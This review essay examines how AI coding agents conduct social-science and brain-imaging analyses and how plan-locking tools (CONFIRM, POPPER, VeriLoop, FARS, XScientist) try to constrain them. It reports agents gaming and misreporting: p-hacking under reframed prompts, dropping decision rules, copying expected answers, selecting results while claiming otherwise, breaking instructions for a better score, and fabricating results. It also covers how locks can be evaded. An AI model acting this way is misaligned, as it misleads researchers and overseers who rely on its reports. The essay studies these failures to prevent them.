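One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5% a year. Both answers are right, because the fund's price rose steeply over the decade. Within each group the estimates barely differed, and the choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation among all 150. For another question, on the quoted bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), the instructions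 defined the measure, and all 150 agents found a decline, typically of about 6% a year.

The choice of analysis also depended on the underlying model. To test whether prices follow a random walk, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard measure (autocorrelation) and every Opus agent used another (the variance ratio). An operator who picks the model therefore partly picks the analysis, before anyone has written a plan. In one respect the agents varied less than people. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, while 58% of the human teams in a similar earlier study compared each period with the one before. The agents' instructions may have steered them towards trends, but the agreement may also come from a bias they share.

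In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (on GPT-5.5) test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, running each agent 20 times. Seventy-three human teams had already tested this question on the same survey data. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 models per run, and Codex estimated 18, close to the figure for the human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

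Each run also produced a design document. The number of outcomes it listed times the number of immigration measures gives a rough count of planned models, which averaged about 20 for Claude Code and 19 for Codex. Every Claude Code run estimated more models than it had planned, 2.6 times as many on average. Codex matched its plans on average, but individual runs estimated anywhere from 2 to 58 models. Human teams also exceeded their plans, estimating 1.8 times as many models. The extra models may have been sensible robustness checks, but a design document that nobody enforces evidently doesn't limit how many results an agent can choose from.

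### Agents that read each other's work

After the first stage of the trading study, each agent received written reviews from two other agents and could revise its report. In their revisions, 42% of the agents changed a measure, and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the estimates remained as spread out as before, because the reviewers had raised different points with different agents.

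Next, every agent read the five top-rated reports. The range covering the middle half of the estimates then shrank by 98% for the quoted spread and by 80% for price impact, which is how far trades move prices. The range more than doubled for the random-walk question, because many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports but calculated it in two incompatible ways. The five reports differed on how to measure volume. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars.

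Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the top reports without judging whether the new measure was better. That seems fair, at least for volume, where the agents mostly exchanged measures. Agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is therefore weak evidence. Under a registered plan, each switch would also be a deviation made after the agent had seen its own and other agents' results. Agents may look at each other's files without being asked to, as some did in a trial run without isolation.

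### Steering by the user

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how two coding agents respond to pressure in 640 sessions, using data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described the task as reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open.

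Running many specifications to show how much an answer varies is good practice, which is presumably why the agents agreed to do it. It becomes a problem when someone then reports the most striking result. An agent's refusal to p-hack is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse the same work when the request sounds more legitimate.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested steering on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs by four older models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The agents investigated whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI tools make programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The five prompts ranged from a sceptical one to one that told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means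 short of inventing data, and not to disclose this in its report.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected a third of them, including 57% of runs under the most demanding prompt and 21% under the sceptical one. Even among the runs it passed, agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often under the most demanding prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Just telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

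Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief alone could influence an agent's analysis. Their agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and worked on four questions, with 20 agents on each side of each question. A short paragraph in the prompt gave the agent a view, such as support for or opposition to immigration. Every prompt called for rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

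On immigration and the welfare state, the two sides' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. The gap was 2.8 points among 42 human teams that had declared their views, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large. Some of the agents' gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. Most of the analyses also looked sound. Across the four questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts read a sample of 40 reports, and 31 of these were passed by most of the experts who read them.

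Newer models do not respond this way. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, the result was much the same: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in line with its assigned belief.

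The rerun also exposed two problems in the original study. The data file that Miao and colleagues distributed assigned some respondents to the wrong country, and they reported the gap in z-statistics between the two sides as −5.7 in the text but −4.2 in a supplementary figure. Neither problem undermines the finding for Sonnet 4.6, because the gap in the rerun was −3.8 with the faulty file and −4.5 with a corrected one.

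| Study | Models | What the prompt did | Effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Stated a belief | Modest |
| Bertran and colleagues | The same four | Demanded the strongest supporting evidence | Support 34 to 66 points higher than under a sceptical prompt |
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | Stated a belief | 72% of the human gap in estimates |
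| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Stated a belief | No shift in estimates or verdicts |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7 | Asked for supporting findings | Support rose from 10% to 90% of runs |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | Stated a belief | No significant results in line with the belief |

The rerun provides the clearest comparison because it kept the task fixed and changed the AI model. It suggests that recent AI models are much harder to steer with a belief alone. Miao and colleagues' design also gave beliefs an unusual amount of room to affect the results, since every agent had to produce a hundred statistical models before choosing one. This difference in design may explain why beliefs had so little effect on the older AI models in the red-card and programming studies.

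Explicit requests, however, still worked on Opus 4.7. When a prompt asked for one compelling finding, four newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, usually reported significant effects in data that contained none.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, even though the figure in the table jumped from 10% to 90%. To get from dozens of estimates to one answer, an analyst needs a decision rule, such as declaring support if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under pressure, Claude Code left out its decision rule entirely rather than loosening it. The other agent tested did not reverse its verdicts in this way.

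Human teams are also not especially disciplined about basing their conclusions on their tests. Among the 73 teams that tested the same hypothesis, the share of a team's tests that supported it explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

Balani and Panda isolated this last step by giving a language model a finished summary of results, which left it nothing to analyse. They varied the instructions and the type of result and collected 480 responses. When they asked for brutal criticism of a study with a real effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under a neutral prompt. When they asked it to find signs of significance in a study too small to show whether there was an effect, it reached an unjustified conclusion in all 30. Usually it claimed confidently that there was no effect, even though the prompt had asked for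 signs of one. An AI judge scored the responses, and the scores for this study depend on a fine distinction between "no effect" and "cannot tell". The model never misjudged the study whose apparent effect had another explanation, perhaps because the summary stated the problem plainly.

Knowing the expected answer can also distort a report. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (on Opus 4.6) and Codex (on GPT-5.3-Codex) to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because something was missing, and both agents recognised this every time. When the researchers added the published paper to the folder, Claude Code missed the problem in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3 of 30, and the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Having the paper slightly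 improved accuracy on the full set of tasks, but an overseer who wants an independent check should probably keep the published answer out of the agent's workspace.

### Selection on results

Miao and colleagues could observe selection as it happened because their agents logged every model. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical estimates. The gap between their estimates widened over the next nine rounds, as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try, and widened again when the agents chose which model to report.

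At one point an agent on each side was looking at the same small negative relationship between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had produced it and decided to adjust for them. Both reactions are defensible. But it is doubtful that the pro-immigration agent would have been as suspicious of a positive estimate, and if not, this is a forking path of the kind Gelman and Loken describe. (The adjustment was not even a good bet for that side. Across all the logged models, it made a negative conclusion more likely.)

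An agent can also choose what to report based on the results without being swayed by the user's views. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna work for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead a briefing with its most compelling finding. After running a regression on one measure of welfare support, the agent described running it on five others as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then led with support for the unemployed because that measure had "the clearest negative estimate", even though this result was unfavorable to a pro-immigration client.

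To test whether the result had driven the choice, the researchers reran the agent on 1,000 smaller datasets, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. In 500 of these, the original analysis gave a p-value at least as low as it had on the full data, and the agent chose that analysis 79 times. In the other 500, the p-value was higher, and the agent chose the analysis 32 times. An agent that ignored its results would have chosen it about equally often in both groups. The client's politics made little difference. On the full data, the agent led with this analysis in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration client and 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration one.

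The same team gave models a famous 1994 dataset on minimum wages and fast-food jobs and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of reruns where that analysis looked favourable and in 7.2% of reruns where it did not. Two stronger OpenAI models behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection, and in one run it wrote that reporting the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. Claude sometimes recognised the dataset, but disguising the data made almost no difference.

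These prompts asked for a compelling result, so the agents that selected results were doing roughly what the user wanted. The experiments don't show how much the same models select when a prompt asks only for an answer. In nearly 98% of the GPT-6-Luna reruns on the minimum-wage data, the agent ran an analysis before it wrote any script to a file, so an operator who wants a plan first has to require one.

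Some research works entirely by selecting on results. For example, Shin ran three searches for better ways to combine forecasts, then tested the winning method from each run once on data from 2017 to 2025, which had not been in the agents' workspace. The table compares each method's typical forecast error with that of a simple average of the forecasts.

| Run | Versions tried | Error in the data searched | Error in the later data |
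|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three runs looked considerably better on the data they had searched. Two kept some advantage on later data, but with only 36 quarters of it, neither improvement was statistically significant.

The runs also drifted from their instructions. Shin asked the agent for a way to tune one particular method without combining it with others, but also encouraged bolder ideas if progress stalled. Run 2 got the best score after it went beyond tuning and built a different kind of method. Shin points out that code enforced the scoring rule but the restriction on methods was only written in the instructions, so an agent could break the restriction to get a better score. An agent could depart from a preregistered plan in the same way if the plan exists only as prose.

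### The agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose using agents to show how unusual a reported result is. Their "agentic bootstrap" has four steps:

1. A language model writes several personas for the question, with beliefs on both sides and one neutral.
2. Several agents analyse the data under each persona and log every model they fit.
3. Reviewer agents correct the models and discard any that still have major errors.
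4. The researcher compares the reported result with the distribution of results from the remaining models.

The comparison gives an "m-value":

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

Unlike a p-value, an m-value is calculated by varying the analysis while keeping the dataset fixed. If 1% of the agents' models gave an estimate as low as the reported one, m would be twice that, or 0.02.

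For the immigration question, 4,392 of more than 6,000 models survived review, and the exercise cost about $100. The middle 95% of z-statistics ran from −5.3 (a strongly significant negative effect) to 2.9 (a significant positive one). Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks among the agents' models. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting by people. Unusual methods could also explain the difference, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that never appeared among the agents' models.

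The m-value depends heavily on which agents supply the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an extreme negative result look ordinary, without any change to the data or the result. They also calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the think-tank analysis, which is unremarkable, yet their reruns had shown that the agent chose this analysis partly for its result. A high m-value therefore doesn't rule out selection, because if most agents lean the same way, a selected result can fall near the middle of their results.

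### What a registered plan would stop

A registered plan can stop an agent from choosing what to report based on the results, if the agent runs the planned analysis and reports it whatever the outcome. A small test by Gunsilius and colleagues suggests that a recent model will do this. They gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions and told it to report one named in advance. It did so in all 200 reruns, whether or not the result was favourable. They also gave it a rule that amounts to p-hacking, which was to report the named regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. The agent followed that rule exactly too. Choosing from a menu is much easier than carrying out a whole study, but the test suggests that an agent's honesty about its plan can depend largely on what its operator tells it to do.

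A plan removes variation between runs only if it is specific. A plan to test whether "trading volume" changed would have allowed both the rise and the fall that the 150 agents found. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented specification from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure.

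However, a precise plan also hides what other reasonable analyses would show. If an operator registers trading volume measured in shares, readers learn that trading fell and may never learn that it rose in dollars. One remedy is to register a multiverse analysis, which runs and reports every analysis in a defined set of reasonable alternatives. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) does something close to this for 324 finance papers, using agents on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. One agent fixes the full set of alternatives before any agent estimates them, and the agents that prepare the data are not allowed to test the effect of interest.

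Steering is the hardest of the three to prevent. A plan blocks requests that arrive after filing, but it does less if it fixes only the quantity to estimate. Bertran and colleagues fixed that quantity in every run and still found gaps of up to 66 points. When Miao and colleagues fixed it in advance, the gap between opposing beliefs stayed about as large, because the agents could still choose controls, samples and models.

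A plan also doesn't help if the user steers the agent while it is writing the plan. Miao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, from a list of analysis choices alone, whether the immigration estimate would be positive or negative. It scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For instance, estimates tended to be negative when the analysis measured the total number of immigrants and positive when it measured new arrivals. Anyone who knows such patterns can use them to choose a plan likely to give the result they want, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking.

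A plan that lists only regressions would also have missed the change in Claude Code's verdicts, since the estimates hardly moved. The plan has to include the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. It is probably safest for the registered script to apply that rule and print "supported" or "not supported", so that the agent's report can't ignore the rule without contradicting the script's output.

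## Systems that fix an agent's plan before it sees results

Software can hold an agent to its plan more firmly than an instruction can. *CONFIRM*, released in November 2026, locks the plan, runs the analysis with fixed code and doesn't let the agent decide whether the result supports the claim. Some other systems let the agent adapt under statistical rules, and others only record what it planned and did so that somebody can compare the two. The evidence that these systems make findings more reliable is weaker than the published results suggest, because most of the tests measure something other than reliability.

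### How CONFIRM works

CONFIRM divides a brain-imaging study between a language model and ordinary code. Suppose the question is whether the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The study then goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a machine-readable plan. It names the outcome (hippocampal volume), the groups (people with dementia and cognitively normal people), the expected direction, the variables to adjust for (age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner), one dataset for the main analysis and another for replication, the number of tests (one) and the criteria for success.
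2. A program checks that the plan has every required field, computes its hash and locks it. Only then does the software read any outcome data.
3. Fixed scripts fit the planned model, repeat it with alternative choices and in the replication dataset, and store the numbers.
4. Five automatic checks, called gates, compare those numbers with the plan's criteria.
5. The model writes a summary, and a program discards any number that differs from the stored record.

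The user picks one of three reporting standards before seeing results. Only the strictest, Full, can label a claim "confirmed".

| Gate | A claim passes if | Standards that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The effect stays significant after correction for the number of tests | Screen, Replicate, Full |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for every recorded site, scanner, field-strength or software difference associated with the predictor | Screen, Replicate, Full |
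| Independent replication | Each replication dataset also shows a significant effect (p < 0.05), pointing the same way | Replicate, Full |
| Power | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations | Full |
| Analytic stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses give a significant effect in the expected direction | Full |

With the default settings, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 175 people per group to pass the power gate. The stability gate runs a small multiverse of analyses, and at least 15 of the 24 for a single brain measure must agree. The analyses vary in whether they adjust for head size, whether they adjust for scanning site, which of three outlier rules they apply and which of two kinds of regression they use. If site differs between the groups, the confound gate would not accept any of the 12 analyses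 that ignore it as the main analysis, so a sound claim can lose points because it fails in analyses that are themselves unsound.

The multiplicity gate divides 0.05 by the largest of three counts:

M = max(declared, logged, observed)

The declared count comes from the plan, the logged count from the agent's interaction history, and the observed count from the number of brain measures the scripts fitted. Suppose an agent declares one test, its log contains 12, and the scripts fitted four measures. M is then 12, the largest of the three, and the threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A result with p = 0.02 would pass with the declared count of one but fails at this threshold, so the agent gains nothing by declaring too few tests.

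The rule can still undercount tests. If the 12 logged tests and the four fitted measures don't overlap, there were 16 tests and the threshold should be about 0.003. The gate also misses any search that wasn't recorded, which is a bigger gap. *CONFIRM* withholds a claim if nobody has documented how the agent selected it, but an operator who searched privately and then supplied a history that left out the search would get the lenient threshold.

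### From a rejected claim to a supported one

One plan tested whether older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. It used cognitively normal participants in OASIS3, a dataset on ageing and Alzheimer's disease, and adjusted for sex, head size and site. But four versions of FreeSurfer, the program that measures brain regions on scans, had processed the images, and the version was associated with the participants' age. The plan did not adjust for the version, so differences between versions could have produced part of the apparent effect. The claim failed the confound gate, and *CONFIRM* withheld it as "fragile".

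The language model then received a diagnosis that identified the missing variable and listed what it had to keep, including the question, the expected direction, the datasets and every threshold. It proposed three revisions, all of which added the software version. The first made no other change. The second also tested a pattern across six brain regions instead of ventricular volume alone. The third also kept only participants aged 65 or older. The system rejected the third without running it because that age group was not among the permitted subgroups.

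The two remaining revisions passed every gate, with a correction for all the analyses tried so far. (After 15 revisions of a one-test plan, for example, the threshold would be 0.05/16.) They still counted only as exploratory, because the search had used the same data. Both then passed on holdout data not used in the search. The original claim failed on the holdout data, but this adds little information, since it still lacked the software version and would presumably fail the same gate again. Ventricles do enlarge with age, so the claim is very likely true, although the analysis the gate rejected was flawed.

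This is a sensible way to handle deviations, because the failed plan keeps its verdict, each revision gets its own plan and a stricter threshold to account for earlier attempts, and the final test uses new data. That final test is essential because few revisions pass it. When GPT-5.5 revised 215 withheld claims with this kind of diagnosis, 70 revisions passed on the search data, but only 17% of those tested on holdout data passed there. When the model was told only that its claim had failed, 49 revisions passed on the search data, and 7% of those tested on holdout data passed there. Small holdout samples explain some of these failures. Even among claims that the system had confirmed at the first attempt, only 25% passed all five gates again on holdout data, and most of the others failed the power gate.

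### What CONFIRM's benchmark measures

The developers tested the gates on NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims with frozen plans and data. For some of the claims, language models proposed labels based on published studies, and experts finalised them. Another 150 claims are controls with a deliberate flaw. Of these, 42 have groups that come mostly from different scanning sites, 42 report the best of many tests without correction, 42 use randomly shuffled diagnoses, 21 have samples that are too small, and three describe effects that don't replicate.

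| Method | Flawed controls accepted (of 150) | Literature-supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evidence rule, adapted from VERITAS | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| One language-model judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significance in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Three language-model critics, adapted from NeuroClaw | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen standard | 3% | 61% | 40% |
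| CONFIRM, Replicate standard | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full standard | 0% | 48% | 13% |

*CONFIRM* accepted at most 3% of the flawed controls, against 23–38% for the four alternatives. It did no better on the real claims, where the Full standard accepted the same share of supported claims as the panel of three critics, and the same share of unsupported ones. The Screen standard recovered 61% of the supported claims but also accepted six of the 15 unsupported ones.

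Nearly all of the advantage on the controls comes from the confound gate. The alternatives accepted 79–100% of the controls with mismatched scanning sites, and when the developers removed this gate from the Full standard, its acceptance of flawed controls rose from 0% to 24%. The Full standard's perfect score is partly built in, because the developers made these controls by leaving out a variable that the gate checks for. The language models' failure is more informative, because they accepted the claims even though the evidence they received included the association between site and diagnosis.

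The strictest standard also withheld 59% of the full set of 51 literature-supported claims, which includes patterns across the whole brain. Of the withheld claims, 87% had failed to replicate in the second dataset. Some of these may be false findings accepted in the literature, and others may be real effects that the second dataset was too small or too different to show.

None of these results measures the benefit of fixing the plan in advance. Every method in the table judged the same frozen claims on the same evidence, so the comparison tests rules for accepting a result. Experiments in the appendix remove gates one at a time, vary the thresholds, change the feedback for revisions or apply the gates to another agent's claims, but no experiment includes an agent that works without a frozen plan. The closest test of a safeguard against hidden searching removes the multiplicity gate from the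 Full standard. This changed nothing, because other gates also rejected every claim that the multiplicity gate rejected. The multiplicity gate may matter more under the Screen standard, which has only two gates.

The lock protects against the agent but not against the operator, who holds the plan, the hash and the data. An outsider who later receives all three can check that they match and rerun the scripts, but cannot tell whether the operator froze other plans for the same question.

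### POPPER: fixing one test at a time

CONFIRM needs the whole plan at the start, which is awkward when a sensible next step depends on the last result, as it often does in biology. POPPER, described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), fixes only the next test. It multiplies the e-values from successive falsification tests and divides the work between two agents. A design agent sees the hypothesis, the earlier tests with their p-values, and the names and descriptions of the columns in a database, but none of the data. It proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a test that could contradict it. Another model rates how relevant the test is to the hypothesis, and the system discards weak proposals. An execution agent then opens the data, writes the code and returns a p-value.

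POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 1/(2√p). It concerns the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein.

| Round | What the agent tested | p | e | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
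| 2 | Whether the activity of ZAP70 and of genes in that pathway rises and falls together across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Whether variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway | No result | – | – |
| 4 | Whether rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues allowed a 10% false-positive rate, so the product of the e-values had to reach 10, and the hypothesis passed in round 4. Multiplying the three e-values in the table gives about 61, twice the published total. POPPER evidently scored the failed third test as if p had been 1, which halves the product. Counting failed tests is useful because each weak test an agent tries lowers the product, and the agent cannot quietly drop the ones that don't work.

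Letting the agent stop whenever it likes also means it needs stronger evidence for a claim. With this conversion, a single test has to reach p = 0.0006 to support a claim at the 5% level, whereas a single preregistered test needs only p = 0.05. An ordinary plan is much more sensitive if the agent can specify its one decisive test in advance.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the data so that no real effect remained. POPPER wrongly accepted 8–10% of hypotheses on three benchmarks, close to its 10% target, and it detected 58–64% of real effects. Replacing e-values with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, raised the false-positive rate to between 17% and 31%. Removing the relevance check raised it by a similar amount, to between 13% and 34%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weak model even in 2025, the rate was 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another. The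 guarantee holds only if the agents' tests are relevant and their p-values are valid, and a weak model often gets one or both wrong.

The proof also assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data, which is unlikely when the databases are public and many papers describe them. The shuffled benchmarks cannot reveal this problem because no papers describe the shuffled data. In addition, the execution agent inspects and cleans the data before it chooses a statistical test, which brings back some of the analytic flexibility that the design agent's restricted view removes. The system could close that gap by requiring a complete script for each test before any agent opens the data.

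### What a hash and a time stamp prove

CONFIRM and POPPER run on the operator's own machines, so an outsider who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence from elsewhere, usually an external time stamp. The operator sends only a hash of the plan to an outside service, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the signed record. The hash doesn't reveal the text, so the plan can stay secret until the operator publishes it. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one.

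*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) builds on RFC 3161, an established internet standard for signed time stamps, and Certificate Transparency, an established public log of website security certificates that accepts additions but no changes. Either can show that a file existed in a particular form by a particular time, but not that the experiment was run afterwards.

A hash chain extends the protection to a whole log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so any change to entry 5 alters the hashes of all later entries. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) uses such a chain for an agent's hypotheses. The agent revises a hypothesis by adding an entry that carries its author's stamp, and the protocol never overwrites or deletes anything. However, the log sits in the run's own directory, so anyone who controls that directory could rewrite entry 5 and recompute all the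 later hashes. If an outside service has already stamped the latest hash, the recomputed one won't match it. Stamping the latest hash regularly therefore protects all entries up to the most recent stamp.

A log's coverage matters as much as its protection. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a standard under which neither an agent nor its operator can later deny that a logged action took place, or dispute its inputs, outputs or place in the sequence. Someone must first decide which kinds of action to log, such as tool calls, file writes or messages between agents. The log will not record an analysis run outside those categories.

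People who test AI models already use local locks, which have the same weakness. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) uses code that will not run unless the plan's hash matches, but it avoids the word "preregistration" because no public registry holds the plan. *LuthorSQL* (2026) hashed its plans privately, and two of them were added to the project's history at the same time as their results.

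### When the agent keeps its own record

The simplest arrangement is to tell the agent to write down its plan and have someone else check it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives a coding agent a broad area, technology applied to societal problems, and lets it choose a question, run the study on a laptop and write the paper. The agent keeps append-only records under version control and commits each plan before the experiment that uses it. A reviewer agent running on another company's model then reruns the analysis from those records and checks that the plans precede the results.

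In two of the five reported runs, the review exposed selective reporting in the first draft. In one, a study of how best to find small wetlands on satellite maps, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. In the other, the agent tested whether a new kind of satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. Before it saw any results, it had planned control analyses with shuffled satellite data and written a rule for qualifying its claim. The shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the draft reported the improvement without applying the rule. After the review, the agent wrote that the data's contribution "was not established".

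That is good evidence both that a written plan can help a reviewer and that writing one doesn't bind the agent. The agent ignored the rule in its own files until someone pointed out the lapse. This is a single case, however, and nobody ran the same studies without plans. The agents labelled 54 of the 83 claims in their final papers as exploratory, so most of them did not test a hypothesis fixed in advance.

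Fujimura also departed from a preregistered plan, which was to evaluate five new runs and exclude a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and cancel the last run, and disclosed this as a deviation. Outsiders can download the records and regenerate the papers' numbers without calling any AI model. They can also see the order of the commits, but whoever controlled the directory could have rewritten that order before publication.

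The ledger in *VeriLoop* (2026), by Yang, Shi and colleagues, adds automatic checks to a record of this kind. For each claim, the agent enters the wording, the measure, the dataset and the part of the data used to choose among models. The claim begins as "proposed" and becomes "supported" only after seven checks. Some of these examine files, for instance to confirm that a log's hash hasn't changed since the agent attached it. Others rely on what the agent declares, including how many random seeds it used and whether it made choices using the test data. A user can waive a failed check by writing a reason, but nothing in the ledger proves that a person wrote it.

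One of the seven checks rejects a claim if its wording changed after the latest evidence arrived. As described, it would still pass a claim that the agent reworded after its first results, if the agent then attached another result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit: the ledger cannot show that a claim existed before the run unless someone saved a copy elsewhere beforehand. In their case study, they registered four hypotheses before training a series of image models, but they rebuilt the ledger after the runs because they had changed the software, so it can't show whether the hypotheses or the results came first.

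The test of VeriLoop used 16 frozen workspaces, each containing the code, logs and report of an agent's study. Seven had a defect. The automatic checks blocked five of the seven, one of them for an unrelated reason, and two of the nine sound workspaces. The checks missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a report whose conclusion overstated its results. OpenAI's Codex, with read-only access to the files, found all seven defects and raised no false alarms.

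These results provide little evidence about registering claims in advance, because Yang and colleagues had removed the ledgers from the workspaces before the audit. They tested the checks on numbers and code, and finished tuning them while they could see the same 16 workspaces. Of 21 new tasks, 18 finished, and the automatic checks wrongly flagged two of 289 numbers. None of the 18 reports contained a defect that the checks could have caught.

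### When separate software keeps the record

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *FARS* that an agent with a long plan may add experiments that nobody requested, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. This is hard to detect later because the same agent runs the study and reports on it, so FARS doesn't leave the record to that agent. A planning agent turns each proposal into an "experiment contract", an ordered list of tasks with instructions for each step. A separate program gives the agent running the study one task at a time. Before each task, another agent reviews how it intends to do the work, and afterwards the program checks that the required outputs exist and saves them under version control.

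Tang and colleagues ran FARS in public for 417 hours. It produced 166 papers on AI at about $1,120 each and posted its plans, code and logs on GitLab, a public code-hosting site, so outsiders can compare what it planned with what it ran. FARS operated the GitLab account itself and could have altered the history, but anyone who had copied the files during the run could show the change.

Volunteer reviewers later checked 140 of the papers against these files and flagged integrity problems in 39 (28%). Of the 282 reviews, 64 described faulty experimental design, a category that includes suppressed unfavourable runs, and 21 described fabricated results. The contract did not prevent misreporting. It sets the order of the tasks and requires outputs to exist, but the agent running each task has full permissions, and other agents write the paper. Tang and colleagues didn't run FARS without the contract,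 so it may still have prevented worse problems.

*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) focuses on preserving the research history. The system stores hypotheses, preregistrations, experiments, results and claims as separate objects, each with its own hash. A correction adds a new object that supersedes the old one, and failed experiments stay visible if the agent recorded them. Links show which objects came from which, and an outsider with the exported files can verify these links and rerun the code.

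To test this, Luo took the records of 20 small machine-learning runs and damaged copies of each in six ways, for example by changing a result or deleting the code. XScientist rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 originals. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and a simple hash of the whole folder did equally well. These simpler methods needed an intact copy for comparison, while XScientist used hashes inside the record and could report more precisely what was wrong. The test did not include plans written after the results.

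Luo acknowledges that XScientist cannot rule out a fabricated record. Its software blocks overwriting, but an operator with direct access to the storage could get around this, invent an entire history and compute matching hashes for it. The time stamps inside the record don't prove that a preregistration came before the experiment, because the operator's own computer supplies them. Sending each preregistration's hash to an outside service before the run would establish the date with very little effort.

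### No test yet with and without a binding plan

No published experiment appears to compare research agents that must keep to a plan with otherwise identical agents that do not have to. *The Little Scientist* (2026) comes closest. It describes a preregistered experiment that removes parts of an agent's scientific routine to see which ones justify the resources they use. In one version, the agent no longer writes predictions before an evaluation. However, the experiment concerns how well agents discover algorithms, not how often they report false findings. Writing a prediction also does not prevent the agent from changing its analysis, as a binding plan would.

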